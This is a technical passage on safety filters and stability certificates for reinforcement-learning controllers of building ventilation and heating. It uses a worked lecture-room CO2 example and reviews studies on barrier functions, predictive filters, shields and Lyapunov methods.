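A fallback to full airflow would bring the room down to 804 ppm, but it would use twenty times the airflow the policy proposed. Projection raises the command only to 0.53 ACH, which puts the estimate exactly at 1,200 ppm. The room is then almost at its limit at the next step, and the filter has to require about 2.0 ACH. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* found the same pattern in its experiments, where projecting onto the edge of the safe actions often left very few safe actions for the next step. Small numerical errors at that edge could also turn a safe action into an unsafe one.

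### The barrier condition

A control barrier function makes the correction start earlier. It is a function h of the state that is non-negative in the safe set, such as h = 1,200 − C for the lecture room. In continuous time the filter requires

dh/dt ≥ −κh

for some positive constant κ. The system may approach the edge quickly when it is far away, but only slowly when it is near. At the edge itself the condition becomes dh/dt ≥ 0, which is Nagumo's test.

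For many plants the command enters the equations linearly, so that dx/dt = m(x) + b(x)u. The barrier condition is then linear in u as well, and the filter has to solve

minimise ‖u − u_prop‖² over u

subject to ∇h(x)·(m(x) + b(x)u) ≥ −κh(x)

This is a quadratic programme, a type of problem that computers solve quickly. Finding a suitable h for a complicated plant is usually the hard part.

A controller that acts in steps can use the condition

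h(xₖ₊₁) ≥ (1 − α)h(xₖ), with 0 < α ≤ 1

where α is the share of the remaining margin that one step may use up. Applying it k times gives h(xₖ) ≥ (1 − α)ᵏh(x₀), which never becomes negative if the system starts in the safe set. With α = 1 the condition only demands that the next state be safe, as in the projection above.

With α equal to one half and a reading of 1,100 ppm, the margin is 100 ppm, so the next reading may be at most 1,150 ppm. The estimate meets this limit if 1,562 − 680a ≤ 600, so the filter raises the command from 0.5 to 1.41 ACH. The table gives the exact resulting concentrations.

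| Filter | Airflow, ACH | CO2 after five minutes, ppm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1,200 |
| Projection onto the limit | 0.53 | 1,198 |
| Barrier, half the margin per step | 1.41 | 1,147 |
| Fallback to full airflow | 10 | 804 |

If the policy keeps proposing 0.5 ACH, the barrier raises the next two commands to 1.71 and 1.85 ACH, and later ones approach 2.0. The concentration approaches the 1,200 ppm limit but does not cross it. While the concentration rises, the straight-line estimate lies above the true curve, so it errs on the safe side. The estimate can be too low when the concentration falls, but the margin is then growing and the barrier condition still holds. With up to 75 people in the room, the concentration therefore stays within the limit both at the readings and between them.

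Suppose 100 people are in the room and the filter still calculates with 75. It sends the same 1.41 ACH, but the next reading is 1,188 ppm instead of 1,147. The filter then sends 1.94 ACH, and ten minutes after the start the room is at 1,234 ppm. Both times, the filter solved its problem correctly but used the wrong value of g.

The excess does not grow indefinitely, because the filter uses new readings and the barrier condition also applies outside the safe set, where h is negative. There the condition requires the excess to shrink by half at each step. The 25 uncounted people add 43 ppm per step, so the room settles 43/α = 87 ppm above the limit, at 1,287 ppm, and the safety guarantee no longer holds. Without feedback, a fixed airflow of 2.0 ACH would have let the room reach 1,460 ppm.

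### A backup plan at every step

The barrier on CO2 looks one step ahead, which isn't enough for slow equipment. If the fans take five minutes to respond, the order sent now has no effect on the next reading, so a one-step condition on that reading cannot determine the order. An engineer could look for a barrier function that includes the pending order. The predictive safety filter of Wabersich and Zeilinger instead searches for a plan at every step:

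minimise ‖u₀ − u_prop‖ over u₀, u₁, …, u_N₋₁

subject to

- x₀ = the measured state
- xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ) for i = 0, …, N − 1
- xᵢ within the limits and uᵢ within the range of the equipment for i = 0, …, N − 1
- x_N in the terminal set S

The terminal set contains states from which a simple, known controller can keep the system within its limits forever. The filter sends only the plan's first command, u₀, to the equipment. The method resembles model predictive control (MPC), but its objective is to stay close to the policy's proposal. If an acceptable plan can start with the proposed command, the smallest distance is zero and the filter passes the command on unchanged.

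Suppose the lecture room is at 1,050 ppm with 75 people, its slow fans are off, and the policy orders them to stay off. The concentration will reach 1,180 ppm in five minutes whatever the order, and would reach 1,310 ppm in ten minutes if the fans stayed off. The terminal set contains all states at or below 1,200 ppm with an order for slightly more than 2.0 ACH already on its way. The filter changes the policy's order to about 1.74 ACH, which holds the concentration at ten minutes to 1,200 ppm, and plans to order slightly more than 2.0 ACH next.

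*Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) argues that if the filter has a plan now, it will also have one at the next step. Suppose the current plan consists of the commands u₀, u₁, …, u_N₋₁ and ends in a state x_N that lies in S. The filter applies u₀, and if the model is exact, the system reaches the planned state x₁. From there, the remaining commands still lead to x_N without breaking a limit. Because S is invariant under the known controller, that controller can supply one more command that keeps the system in S. The remaining commands and this additional one form a new N-step plan. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so a filter that has a plan at the start will always have one.

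Five minutes later, the concentration in the room is 1,180 ppm and the fans are running at 1.74 ACH. The next planned order is still available, and a second order of the same size completes the new plan. The filter can choose a different plan if it finds one that stays closer to the policy's new proposal.

The 2018 version allows a weaker terminal set, which the system may leave as long as the known controller keeps it within the limits. The last part of the argument then no longer holds, so the filter may not find a full plan. If it doesn't, it searches for a plan of N − 1 steps, which the rest of the old plan provides, then N − 2, and so on. When no steps of the old plan remain, the known controller takes over.

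Real models have errors, so the filter plans against tighter limits the further ahead it looks. At step i the plan may use only a share 1 − εᵢ of each limit, where

εᵢ = ε(1 − ρ^(i/2))/(1 − ρ^(1/2))

Here ε sets the margin for one step, and ρ, between 0 and 1, describes how well feedback can remove a deviation from the plan. Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that for every ε, the filter works if the model error is small enough. If a plan exists at the start, the system stays within its limits at all later steps with at least a chosen probability. The theorem assumes a known terminal set, a plant that can track nearby trajectories, and an error bound that holds with the chosen probability.

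Their demonstration is weaker than the theorem because they chose the theorem's constants by simulating random cases. A policy learned to swing a simulated pendulum upright, to 180°, without passing 185°. It succeeded after eight attempts, or 30 seconds of operation, without breaking any limits, and the filter intervened less often as the model improved. The same learning method broke the limits without the filter.

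### Shields

If the plant has a finite number of states and actions, a computer can work out the permitted actions in advance. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe the calculation as a game in which the controller chooses an action and the environment responds with the worst possible outcome. As in the computation of an invariant set, the algorithm starts with the set of safe states and repeatedly removes those from which every action could lead outside the set, until nothing changes. The resulting table, called the shield, lists for each remaining state the actions that can only lead to remaining states. The computation time grows in proportion to the size of the model.

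Suppose the concentration in the lecture room is divided into cells 10 ppm wide and the fans can be off or run at 2.5, 5 or 10 ACH. With 75 people and the fans off, the concentration rises by 130 ppm per step. The shield must check the upper edge of each cell, so it permits "off" only in cells up to 1,060 ppm. In the next cell, which ends at 1,070 ppm, the worst case would exceed the limit by 0.1 ppm. The other settings are safe in every cell, because even 2.5 ACH moves the concentration towards 1,045 ppm. At 1,100 ppm the shield therefore removes "off", and the policy chooses among the other three settings.

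A shield can act before or after the policy chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the policy a list of permitted actions, which suits networks that score each action, such as the DQN that chose among 90 louvre angles in the mine study. A post-shield replaces the policy's choice if it is forbidden. This is easier to add to an existing policy, but it can slow learning if the program credits the reward to the rejected action instead of the one the equipment carried out.

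Absolute safety may be impossible, for instance when a sensor can fail at any moment. A shield can then block actions whose risk over a fixed number of steps exceeds a threshold, but it must keep track of risks already taken. Könighofer and colleagues give an example with a 10% limit on the total risk over four steps and a risky action that fails one time in ten. If the shield ignored earlier risks, it would permit the risky action at every step, because the policy could always choose safe actions afterwards. A policy that took the risky action four times would have a 34% chance of failing.

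Könighofer and colleagues write that current methods handle models with billions of states. The seven-zone example had 18 trillion, even without temperature.

### Results from heating and cooling

None of the following studies filters a policy for CO2. They control heat, and most of their guarantees are weaker than their wording suggests.

In *Safe reinforcement learning for multi-energy management systems with known constraint functions*, Ceusters, Ramirez Camargo and colleagues (2022) simulated a site with a boiler, a heat pump, a combined heat and power (CHP) unit, wind and solar power, and storage for heat and electricity. Every 15 minutes, a policy sets the output of the controllable equipment. The heat produced must match demand to within a tolerance they set at 15% of total demand. Before each action, learned models predict how much heat it will produce.

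They tested two ways of handling an action that fails the check. SafeFallback replaces it with a priority rule that uses the CHP unit first and the boiler for the rest. GiveSafe penalises the policy and has it choose again until an action passes. They also included OptLayer, an earlier projection method, for comparison. The score in the table combines energy cost and heat mismatch, relative to a trained policy without a filter. Results are averages over five runs.

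| Filter | Score before training, % | Score after training, % | Mismatch before, % of demand | Mismatch after, % of demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5 | 100.0 | 146.0 | 21.0 |
| SafeFallback | 94.6 | 102.9 | 7.0 | 10.1 |
| GiveSafe | 82.8 | 98.2 | 15.0 | 10.0 |
| OptLayer (projection) | 77.8 | 104.0 | 15.6 | 10.4 |

With SafeFallback, even random actions scored 94.6%, largely because most of them failed the check and the priority rule controlled the site instead. Training raised both the score and the mismatch, as the policy used part of the tolerance to save energy. Projection had the highest final score but requires solving a harder optimisation problem. With random actions, it took 0.23 seconds per step on average and 6.4 seconds at worst, compared with 0.04 and 0.14 seconds for SafeFallback. All of these times are short for a controller that acts every 15 minutes.

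The mismatch never exceeded 15% during training. Ceusters and colleagues treat this observation as proof of what they call a hard-constraint guarantee, but the check relies on learned models for which only average errors are known, up to 1.4% of each unit's range. SafeFallback also never checks its fallback rule. At a heat demand of 1.1 MW, the rule assigns 1.0 MW to the CHP unit and 0.1 MW to the boiler, whose minimum output is 0.2 MW. The wide tolerance absorbs that error, but a tighter one might not. GiveSafe doesn't limit the number of attempts, so a real controller would need a fallback for when time runs out.

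Data centres have a stricter limit. *Toward Physics-Guided Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Green Data Center Cooling Control*, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, describes a policy that sets the temperature and flow of the cooling air every 15 minutes and must keep the air in the hot zone at or below 32 °C. The policy first learns from past data to imitate a conventional controller. As it continues to learn, a filter called Safari predicts the temperature with a heat-balance equation, much like the CO2 balance of the lecture room, and replaces any action predicted to exceed the limit with the nearest one predicted to stay within it.

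In simulations driven by the recorded workload of 4,000 servers, a policy with only a penalty in its reward exceeded the 32 °C limit 3,446 times during learning. The filter reduced this to 42 times, and to 18 when it assumed the steepest increase in workload seen in past data. Half of those 18 violations were less than 0.34 °C over the limit. The safest version used 82.2 kW on average, compared with 79.5 kW for the penalty alone and 110.7 kW for the conventional controller.

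Violations still occurred, so safety here is observed rather than proved. One probable cause is that the filter checks the predicted average temperature over the 15 minutes rather than the highest. In the lecture room, the same check would let the policy switch off the fans at 1,100 ppm, because the average over the next five minutes would be 1,165 ppm, even though the room would end at 1,230 ppm. Wang and colleagues consider a guarantee difficult because the workload is random. They suggest a standby cooling unit as a final safeguard, with a monitor that checks the temperature every second or so.

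Huo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Management of Grid-Interactive Efficient Buildings via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also use projection, but their filter checks the steady state. It permits a cooling rate only if the house would eventually settle between the temperature limits. In simulation the temperature stayed between 18 and 22 °C, which they attribute to the filter having the exact parameters of the simulated house. They show mathematically that the house converges to a steady state, but the temperature could still leave the limits before then, for example when hot walls warm the air before it cools.

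The heating study with an adaptive filter guarantees something else altogether. In Jüni, Montazeri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Heating Control and Demand-side Flexibility*, the operator of the power grid asks a building to use, say, 30% less energy than usual during a window of up to ten hours. The filter enforces this energy budget. If E is the energy left in the budget and n the number of steps left, it caps the opening of the heating valve at

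(E/n)(1 + τ)

The tolerance τ is larger when the room is cold or electricity is cheap, and it shrinks towards the end of the window.

Jüni and colleagues report full compliance with the requests in simulations of a bedroom in a Swiss research building. They give no theorem, though a proof could be short. If energy use is proportional to valve opening, one step can use at most (1 + τ)/n of the remaining budget, where τ is the tolerance and n is the number of steps left. The step stays within the budget as long as τ is at most n − 1, so the tolerance would have to be zero only in the last step. Jüni and colleagues write that the tolerance tightens gradually but do not state that it reaches zero.

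Even with that proof, the room could get too cold. Over a simulated month, deviations from the comfort range totaled 103.56 K h with the filtered policy, 100.56 K h with the same policy unfiltered, and 97.12 K h with a simple on/off rule. The filtered policy used about half as much energy as the on/off rule. In ventilation, a filter that caps the fans' energy use would similarly not guarantee that CO2 stays within its limit, and could force it over.

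### Filtering during training or only in operation

Engineers can add a filter to a finished policy or train the policy with the filter in place. Adding it afterwards is simpler, but the filter then makes corrections that the policy never encountered in training. In the lecture room, a policy that had learned to save energy by ventilating at 0.5 ACH would keep choosing that rate, and the filter would in effect control the ventilation whenever the room was close to the limit.

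A policy trained with the filter may not learn to avoid the actions that the filter corrects. At 1,100 ppm, every proposal from 0 to 1.41 ACH results in the same command, the same concentration and the same reward. Training therefore doesn't favor 1.41 over 0, and the policy might propose leaving the fans off every time. This does no harm while the filter is running, but if someone later removes the filter, the room has no protection.

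*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* compared several remedies on a simulated pendulum and a simulated drone, with five learning algorithms and ten random seeds for each. The program can record the proposed action with the reward that followed, record the corrected action instead, or add a penalty to the reward whenever the filter intervenes. On the drone task, the penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, and policies trained with it outperformed the average of those trained without a filter. Recording the corrected action helped with projection but made results worse with replacement, probably because replacement changes the action more.

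The benchmark also compared the filters. With the plain recording method, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned more reward on average than projection or masking, which restricts the policy's choice in advance, as a pre-shield does. Random replacement also intervened least. No filtered policy violated a limit, as the proof guarantees, whereas the unfiltered ones still did after their training had converged. The proof requires a safe starting state and a model that covers everything the real system can do. The test used a known set of disturbances, so it could not show whether such a model would be available for a real building.

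*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) aims to train walking robots that do not need a filter in operation. During training, a barrier filter corrects the policy's actions, and an extra reward term encourages the policy to propose actions that already meet the barrier condition. A humanoid robot running the trained policy avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without the filter. This is evidence that a policy can learn the filter's behaviour, but the barrier proof no longer applies once the filter is removed.

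For a building, it seems best to train with both the filter and a penalty for corrections, then keep the filter in place during operation. The penalty makes corrections rare, but the safety proof depends on the filter. Könighofer and colleagues add that a fixed filter does not prevent learning from converging, because the plant and the filter together form an ordinary learning problem. This argument fails if the filter changes during training.

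### When no correction exists

A filter can reach a state in which no action satisfies its conditions, sometimes because a condition is too strict even though the plant is in no danger. Suppose an engineer makes the lecture-room barrier more cautious by setting α to 0.1. When the room is full of fresh air, at 420 ppm, the margin is 780 ppm and the concentration may rise by at most 78 ppm in the next step. With 75 people it rises by 88 ppm even at full airflow, because outdoor air hardly dilutes indoor air that is just as fresh. The filter therefore has no solution, although the room is in its safest possible state. An α of 0.17 or more avoids this, and an engineer should check for such cases over the whole safe set before installation.

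Numerical error can also make projection fail. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that this happened often, and recommends reusing the previous solution or switching to a fallback controller when it does. Largely because of these failures and the extra programming, it advises against projection unless the engineer already has a barrier function or an MPC model.

The most serious case is a disturbance outside the stated bounds. If extra visitors push the lecture room to 1,250 ppm before leaving, the predictive filter cannot find a plan that meets the limit at every step, because the first state already exceeds it. The filter then provides no command when the room needs one. Wabersich and Zeilinger's 2021 method first solves a separate problem to find the smallest violations that make a plan possible, then permits only those. In the lecture room, it would accept the current 50 ppm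 excess and require the next reading to be back at 1,200 ppm, which takes about 2.7 ACH with 75 people.

Relaxing the limits in this way ensures that a plan exists, but not that the system will return to the safe set. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore tighten the limits gradually along the plan and put a barrier function on its last state. They prove that the smallest total violation then decreases at each step until it reaches zero, assuming the model is accurate again after the disturbance. This guarantee covers only recovery from a violation, so a requirement with a strict limit still has to list the event as an exception.

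### Caution and model error

A filter that is too cautious wastes energy without making the room any safer. The steady-state check of Huo and colleagues would require the lecture room to run its fans at 2.0 ACH as soon as 75 people came in, even if the air was still fresh. With the barrier and α of one half, the fans can stay off for the first 20 minutes, until the room reaches 940 ppm. The predictive filter can also be too cautious when its limits tighten quickly. With the constants from the pendulum example, it could use only about 62% of each limit by the end of a 20-step plan.

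A single error bound for the whole operating range has to cover the region where the model is least accurate, which makes the filter more cautious elsewhere. Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter can use a smaller bound because it restricts plans to states and actions for which the model is accurate, and avoids the least accurate region until more data are available. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* also describes methods that learn the size of disturbances from data. The resulting bounds are less cautious, but they hold only if the data include the worst case.

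If the filter always assumes 100 people and only 75 are present, the room settles at 1,113 ppm and the fans supply 2.25 ACH instead of 2.0. This margin adds about 12% to the airflow and keeps the guarantee for up to 100 people. A reliable occupancy count would save most of the extra air, but an unreliable one would bring back the earlier violation.

The model's form matters as well as its average accuracy. Wang and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the data centre's temperature from records of safe operation, and it predicted badly in unsafe states, which those records did not contain. The heat-balance equation, fitted to the same records, had an average error below 0.9 °C on test data that included unsafe states. The CO2 balance equation has the same advantage over a network trained only on days with good air.

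A filter can also check its model while it runs. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes earlier work in which a monitor compares each observed change with the model's prediction. In the lecture room with 25 uncounted people, the first reading is 41 ppm higher than the filter's model predicts. A constant sensor error would not hide this, because the monitor can compare the rise between readings. The room is then at 1,188 ppm, and switching to full airflow still prevents the violation. From a start at 1,100 ppm, this works for up to 107 people. With 150 people, the first reading that reveals the error is 1,270 ppm, which is too late, so the filter would need a larger margin, more frequent readings or a sensor that detects people as they come in.

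## Proving that the controlled system is stable

A safety filter keeps a room within its limits but does not make it settle at the target, so showing that it will settle takes a different kind of proof. Fans and dampers can overshoot the target, overcorrect and overshoot again for as long as the system runs, which engineers call hunting. Hunting wears out the equipment and wastes energy even when the air stays within its limits.

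### Hunting in the lecture room

Suppose the lecture room has 75 people in it and a target of 1,000 ppm. Holding that level takes 1,562/580, or about 2.69 ACH. Every five minutes a policy reads the CO2 concentration C and sets the airflow to

a = 2.69 + K(C − 1,000)

within the fans' range of 0 to 10 ACH. The gain K is the number of ACH that the policy adds for each ppm above the target.

With K = 0.05 and a first reading of 1,010 ppm, the next readings are 986, 1,019, 975, 1,035, 954 and 1,066 ppm. The swings stop growing only because the fan speed cannot fall below zero. The readings then keep moving between about 905 and 1,075 ppm, while the fans alternate between off (or nearly off) and 4.5 to 6.4 ACH. With K = 0.02, the second reading is 999 ppm, and later readings stay close to the target.

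The hunting policy can still earn a high expected reward. It never crosses 1,200 ppm, and its average airflow is only 2.4% higher than that of a steady policy at 1,000 ppm. It would even score higher than a steady policy at 950 ppm, which needs 2.95 ACH, if the reward subtracted a fixed amount per air change and penalised CO2 only above 1,200 ppm. Real fans draw power roughly in proportion to the cube of the airflow, so the swings would use more than four times as much fan energy as steady operation. A developer can make hunting less likely by including this cubic relationship in the reward or penalising abrupt changes, but neither proves that the controlled system is stable.

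### The Lyapunov conditions

The standard proof uses a Lyapunov function V, which assigns a number to every state, much as a ball in a bowl has a height at every position. Let x be the deviation from the target and f(x) the deviation one step later under the policy. In the discrete-time form used by Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, the conditions are

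- V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 for every other x
- V(f(x)) < V(x) for every x other than 0 with V(x) ≤ c

If V and f are continuous and the states with V(x) ≤ c form a closed and bounded set, a system that starts in this set stays there and converges to the target. The set is invariant because V starts at or below c and only falls. Since V cannot fall below zero, it must approach some limit. If that limit were positive, the system would stay at least a certain distance from the target, where every step lowers V by at least some fixed amount. Enough such steps would make V negative, so the limit must be zero.

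The set is called a region of attraction. The method is useful because it replaces a question about all future steps with a condition on one step. However, it is hard to find V and to check the condition at every state.

### How strongly the policy may respond

For the lecture room, V = x² is enough. The straight-line estimate from the safety filter gives the next reading as C + (1,562 − a(C − 420))/12. Inserting the policy and writing x for C − 1,000 gives

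x_next = x + (1,562 − (2.69 + Kx)(580 + x))/12

The constant terms cancel, since 2.69 × 580 is 1,562, which leaves

x_next = (0.776 − 48.3K)x − (K/12)x²

Here 0.776 is 1 − 2.69/12, the share of a deviation that remains after five minutes of constant ventilation, and 48.3 is 580/12. Close to the target the x² term is negligible, so each step multiplies the deviation by m = 0.776 − 48.3K and V by m². V shrinks if m lies between −1 and 1, which means

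−0.0046 < K < 0.037

The room settles even with K = 0, because constant ventilation is stable by itself. According to the straight-line estimate, when K is above 0.037, each correction overshoots by more than the error it corrects. Solving the balance equation exactly raises this upper bound to 0.042, so the estimate is conservative.

These bounds apply only to small deviations. For K = 0.02, V also decreases when the deviation is large. Between 865 and 1,365 ppm, the airflow set by the policy is within the fans' capacity, and each step reduces the deviation to at most 80% of its previous value. Below that range, the fans are off and the concentration rises towards the target by 130 ppm per step. Above it, the fans run at 10 ACH, and each reading is closer to the target than the last. The region of attraction therefore includes every concentration from the outdoor level upwards.

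### One step of delay

Now suppose that the reading is five minutes old when the policy uses it. Fans that take five minutes to respond have the same effect. Near the target,

x_next = 0.776x − 48.3K x_prev

where x_prev is the deviation one step earlier. V = x² no longer works. If the room is exactly on target but was 100 ppm too high five minutes ago, the policy ventilates too much and V rises from zero. The function has to include both readings, and one that does is

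V = x² − 0.776 x x_prev + 48.3K x_prev²

Substituting x_next into V shows that each step multiplies V by 48.3K. V is positive for every nonzero deviation if K exceeds 0.0031, and it shrinks at each step if K is below 1/48.3, about 0.021. For positive gains below 0.0031, V can be negative, but the system is still stable because deviations die away without oscillating.

One step of delay thus lowers the largest stable gain from 0.037 to 0.021 (from 0.042 to 0.023 with the exact solution). Two steps, for instance from an old reading combined with slow fans, lower it to about 0.014. A policy with K = 0.03 would settle in a simulator without delay, but in a building with one step of delay, its deviations would grow by about 20% per step until the fans reached their limits. The simulator therefore has to include the delay, or the proof has to leave a margin for it.

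Acting more often helps if the delay shrinks too. With one-minute steps and a one-minute delay, the bound rises to about 0.10.

### Reading the gain from a neural network

Close to the target, a neural network behaves as if it had a constant K, equal to the slope of its output with respect to the CO2 input. The software used for training can compute this slope directly. Developers usually rescale inputs and outputs, so the slope has to be converted to the units of K. If the network takes the CO2 concentration in thousands of ppm and returns a fraction of 10 ACH, a slope of s in these units corresponds to K = 0.01s, and the bounds of 0.037 and 0.021 become slopes of 3.7 and 2.1. If the network has several inputs that depend on past readings or commands, the proof requires the slope for each of them, and V has to include the same quantities.

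The slope at one point doesn't show whether the output jumps at 1,050 ppm. It is easier to check the whole range by finding which airflows make V = x² decrease. If there is no delay, the next deviation must be smaller in size than the present one. With 75 people, this condition gives a band of permitted airflows for each reading.

| CO2 reading, ppm | Airflow must lie between, ACH |
|---|---|
| 900 | 0 and 3.25 |
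| 950 | 0.68 and 2.95 |
| 1,050 | 2.48 and 4.38 |
| 1,100 | 2.30 and 5.83 |
| 1,200 | 2.00 and 8.16 |

At 1,000 ppm the band narrows to the single value 2.69, where its edges have slopes of −0.0046 and 0.037, the two bounds on K. Any continuous policy whose output stays inside the band at every reading makes the room settle, however irregular its curve. Bounds on the whole network can therefore be used to check stability, by showing whether its output stays inside the band.

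The band holds only for 75 people. If 150 people come and the policy still uses 2.69 ACH as its base with K = 0.02, the system is still stable, but the room settles at 1,096 ppm instead of 1,000. A proof for a room with changing attendance must either treat each resting concentration separately or show that the concentration ends up within a range.

### Learning the plant's behaviour safely

The lecture-room calculation assumes a known model. Berkenkamp and colleagues showed how to keep a Lyapunov proof while the model is still being learned. They describe the unknown part of the plant with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the next state along with a standard deviation σ, which is small near past measurements and large elsewhere. Instead of the predicted V, the proof uses the highest plausible one:

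V(μ) + L_V βσ

where μ is the predicted next state, L_V is the Lipschitz constant of V and β sets how many standard deviations the proof allows for.

No computer can check infinitely many states, so the method checks a grid. If every state lies within a distance τ of a grid point, it is enough that the upper estimate at each grid point is below

V(x) − (L_V L_f(L_π + 1) + L_V)τ

where L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the plant and the policy. The subtracted term covers everything that V and its next value could do between grid points. A steep policy needs a finer grid.

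Very close to the target this test must fail, because the decrease in V goes to zero while the subtracted term does not. The method therefore assumes that a starting policy is already stable in some small region. It then takes measurements only where the system is sure to stay in the region of attraction, updates the model and the policy, and computes a larger region. With probability at least 1 − δ, every region it computes lies inside the true region of attraction.

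The theorem requires a deterministic plant, Lipschitz continuity, a suitable V, and error estimates that hold for all states and actions at once. Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the method on a simulated inverted pendulum with two state variables, angle and angular velocity. The policy was a network with two hidden layers of 32 units. After 50 measurements the proved region had grown well beyond the initial one, and the pendulum never fell during learning. The experiment has a weaker guarantee than the theorem because they fixed β at 2 for faster learning, which makes the error estimate likely to hold at each state separately but not at every state at once.

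A lecture room would partly suit this method because it has a simple physical model and a safe starting policy. But the theorem assumes that the same state and action always lead to the same result, which isn't true of a room where the size of the audience affects the result and isn't measured.

### Certificates for random disturbances

For disturbances with a known probability distribution, V has to fall only on average. Mathematicians call a random quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its present one a supermartingale. Ansaripour, Chatterjee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Provably Stabilizing Neural Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, use this idea to prove that a system eventually enters a chosen set and stays there, with probability 1. Their conditions, for positive numbers ε, M and δ, are

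- V(x) ≥ 0 everywhere
- the expected next value of V is at most V(x) − ε wherever V(x) ≥ M
- V(x) ≥ M + L_V Δ + δ everywhere outside the chosen set

where Δ is the largest distance the state can move in one step.

The second condition pulls the system into the inner region where V is at most M. A random disturbance can push it out again, but the first step out raises V to at most M + L_V Δ. To leave the chosen set, V would have to climb by a further δ while tending to fall. A standard inequality for supermartingales limits the probability of this to

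p = (M + L_V Δ)/(M + L_V Δ + δ)

The system returns to the inner region after each exit, so the probability of leaving N times is at most pᴺ, which goes to zero as N grows. Earlier certificates of this kind assumed that the system could not leave the set after entering it.

These bounds can be very loose. In the lecture room, with K = 0.02, V = |x| and concentrations between 420 and 1,200 ppm, one five-minute step from 1,200 ppm lowers the concentration by 234 ppm. The chosen set would have to extend more than 234 ppm either side of the target, which takes it past the 1,200 ppm limit, so this V gives no useful guarantee.

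One-minute steps work better. Suppose attendance varies at random by up to 10 people around 75, which adds or removes at most 3.5 ppm a minute. The concentration then changes by at most 62 ppm in a step, and V falls on average wherever the deviation is at least 20 ppm. With M = 20, Δ = 62 and δ = 18, the conditions hold for the range from 900 to 1,100 ppm. The formula gives an upper bound of 82% on the chance of leaving that range after reaching the inner region, but the room never leaves it, because once within 20 ppm of the target it stays within 20 ppm. The bound is therefore of little use here, although the conclusion about the long run is correct.

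The theorem also assumes that each disturbance is independent of the previous ones. This fits buildings poorly, because people who enter a lecture usually stay for an hour. An engineer can fix this by including the number of people in the state, but this adds a dimension.

### Training the policy and the certificate together

For most plants nobody can write down V by hand, so Ansaripour and colleagues represent both V and the policy as neural networks. A learner adjusts both networks to reduce violations of the conditions at sampled states. A verifier then checks the conditions over the whole state space, using a grid and the same kind of margin as Berkenkamp and colleagues. It adds any states that fail to the learner's training data, and the cycle repeats. If none fail, the proof is complete. The procedure may also run out of time without an answer, which does not mean that the policy is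 unstable.

This procedure needs a known model of the plant and a known distribution of disturbances. Ansaripour and colleagues tested it in simulation on a linear system with limited control and on a pendulum, each with two state variables and random noise. The networks had two hidden layers of 128 units. The procedure took five rounds and 61 minutes on the linear system, and four rounds and 44 minutes on the pendulum.

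The sets in which they proved stability were large. For the linear system, the set was the whole state space except two corners that make up 3% of it. For the pendulum, the excluded corners made up less than 2%. The learned functions imply that the systems settle in smaller regions inside these sets, but the main result shows only that the pendulum eventually stays out of the two corners, which it could do without standing upright.

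Supermartingales can also prove that a system probably reaches a target without entering an unsafe region first. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) requires V to be at most 1 at the start and at least λ in the unsafe region, and to shrink on average by a factor γ per step until the system reaches the target. If reaching the unsafe region takes at least N steps, the probability of success is at least 1 − γᴺ/λ. In an example with λ = 100 and γ = 0.99, the factor γᴺ, which an earlier bound lacked, raises the proved probability from 99% to 99.87%.

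The test was a simulated agent that had to cross a square of nine rooms without touching the walls. A single policy for the whole route sometimes hit a wall, and the verifier could not certify it. Dividing the route into legs between neighbouring or nearby rooms, each with its own policy, produced a certified route of three legs. But the proved minimum probabilities of success for individual legs included 57.7% and 75.1%, and these multiply along the route. Two legs at 75.1% and 71.4% together guarantee only 53.6%, whereas an owner who accepts one bad day in twenty would need 95%. The true probabilities were probably much higher, since the agent never touched a wall in the plotted runs.

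### Using the critic as a Lyapunov function

Many learning algorithms already train a critic, a network that estimates the total future cost from each state. Without discounting, this total v satisfies v(x) = c(x) + v(x_next), where c is the cost of the current step, so v falls by c(x) at every step. If the cost is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, v is a Lyapunov function. Berkenkamp and colleagues used this to obtain V for their pendulum. With a discount factor γ, v falls only if c(x) is greater than (1 − γ)v(x), which is not guaranteed.

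An ordinary ventilation reward breaks the first requirement too. Holding 1,000 ppm takes fan energy, so the cost at the target is not zero. The future cost reaches its minimum below the target, when the room is full of fresh air and the fans can stay off for a while. A developer who wants a Lyapunov critic therefore has to train a separate critic on the distance from the target.

Even then the critic is only an approximation. Osinenko, Yaremenko and colleagues (2024), in *Critic as Lyapunov function (CALF)*, handle its errors with a fallback controller that is known to be stable. At each step, the program searches for critic weights that put the critic's value at least a fixed amount ν below its value at the last successful search, while keeping it between two multiples of the squared distance from the target. If it finds them, the learned action remains in use; otherwise the fallback acts.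 They prove that the combination is stable whenever the fallback is.

The theorem guarantees stability by ensuring that the learned policy eventually stops acting. If the critic's value starts at 100, must stay above zero, and must fall by at least 1 each time the learned policy acts, the policy can act at most 99 times. After that, the fallback controls the plant alone. This is acceptable for a robot that drives to a destination. In a room that holds a steady concentration all day, however, the fallback would be in control most of the time, and the learned policy could improve only the approach to the target.

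Osinenko and colleagues simulated a wheeled robot that had to reach a target beyond a penalized area. The robot's state had three variables, two for position and one for direction. With their method, the robot reached the target for all 25 random seeds and learned to drive around the penalized area, which it did not do under the fallback. A planner with a 15-step horizon performed even better, but it needed a model. Without the added conditions, the underlying learning algorithm never got the robot to the target.

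*NLBAC* drops the fallback proof and turns the Lyapunov condition into a training constraint. Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *NLBAC*, train a critic L on the distance from the goal and require

L(x_next) ≤ (1 − β)L(x)

with β here a fixed rate of decrease. On paper the constraint applies at every state. In practice the program imposes it on batches of recorded states, with a learned model predicting the next one, and nobody checks the finished network. The result is a policy trained to be stable, without a certificate that it is.

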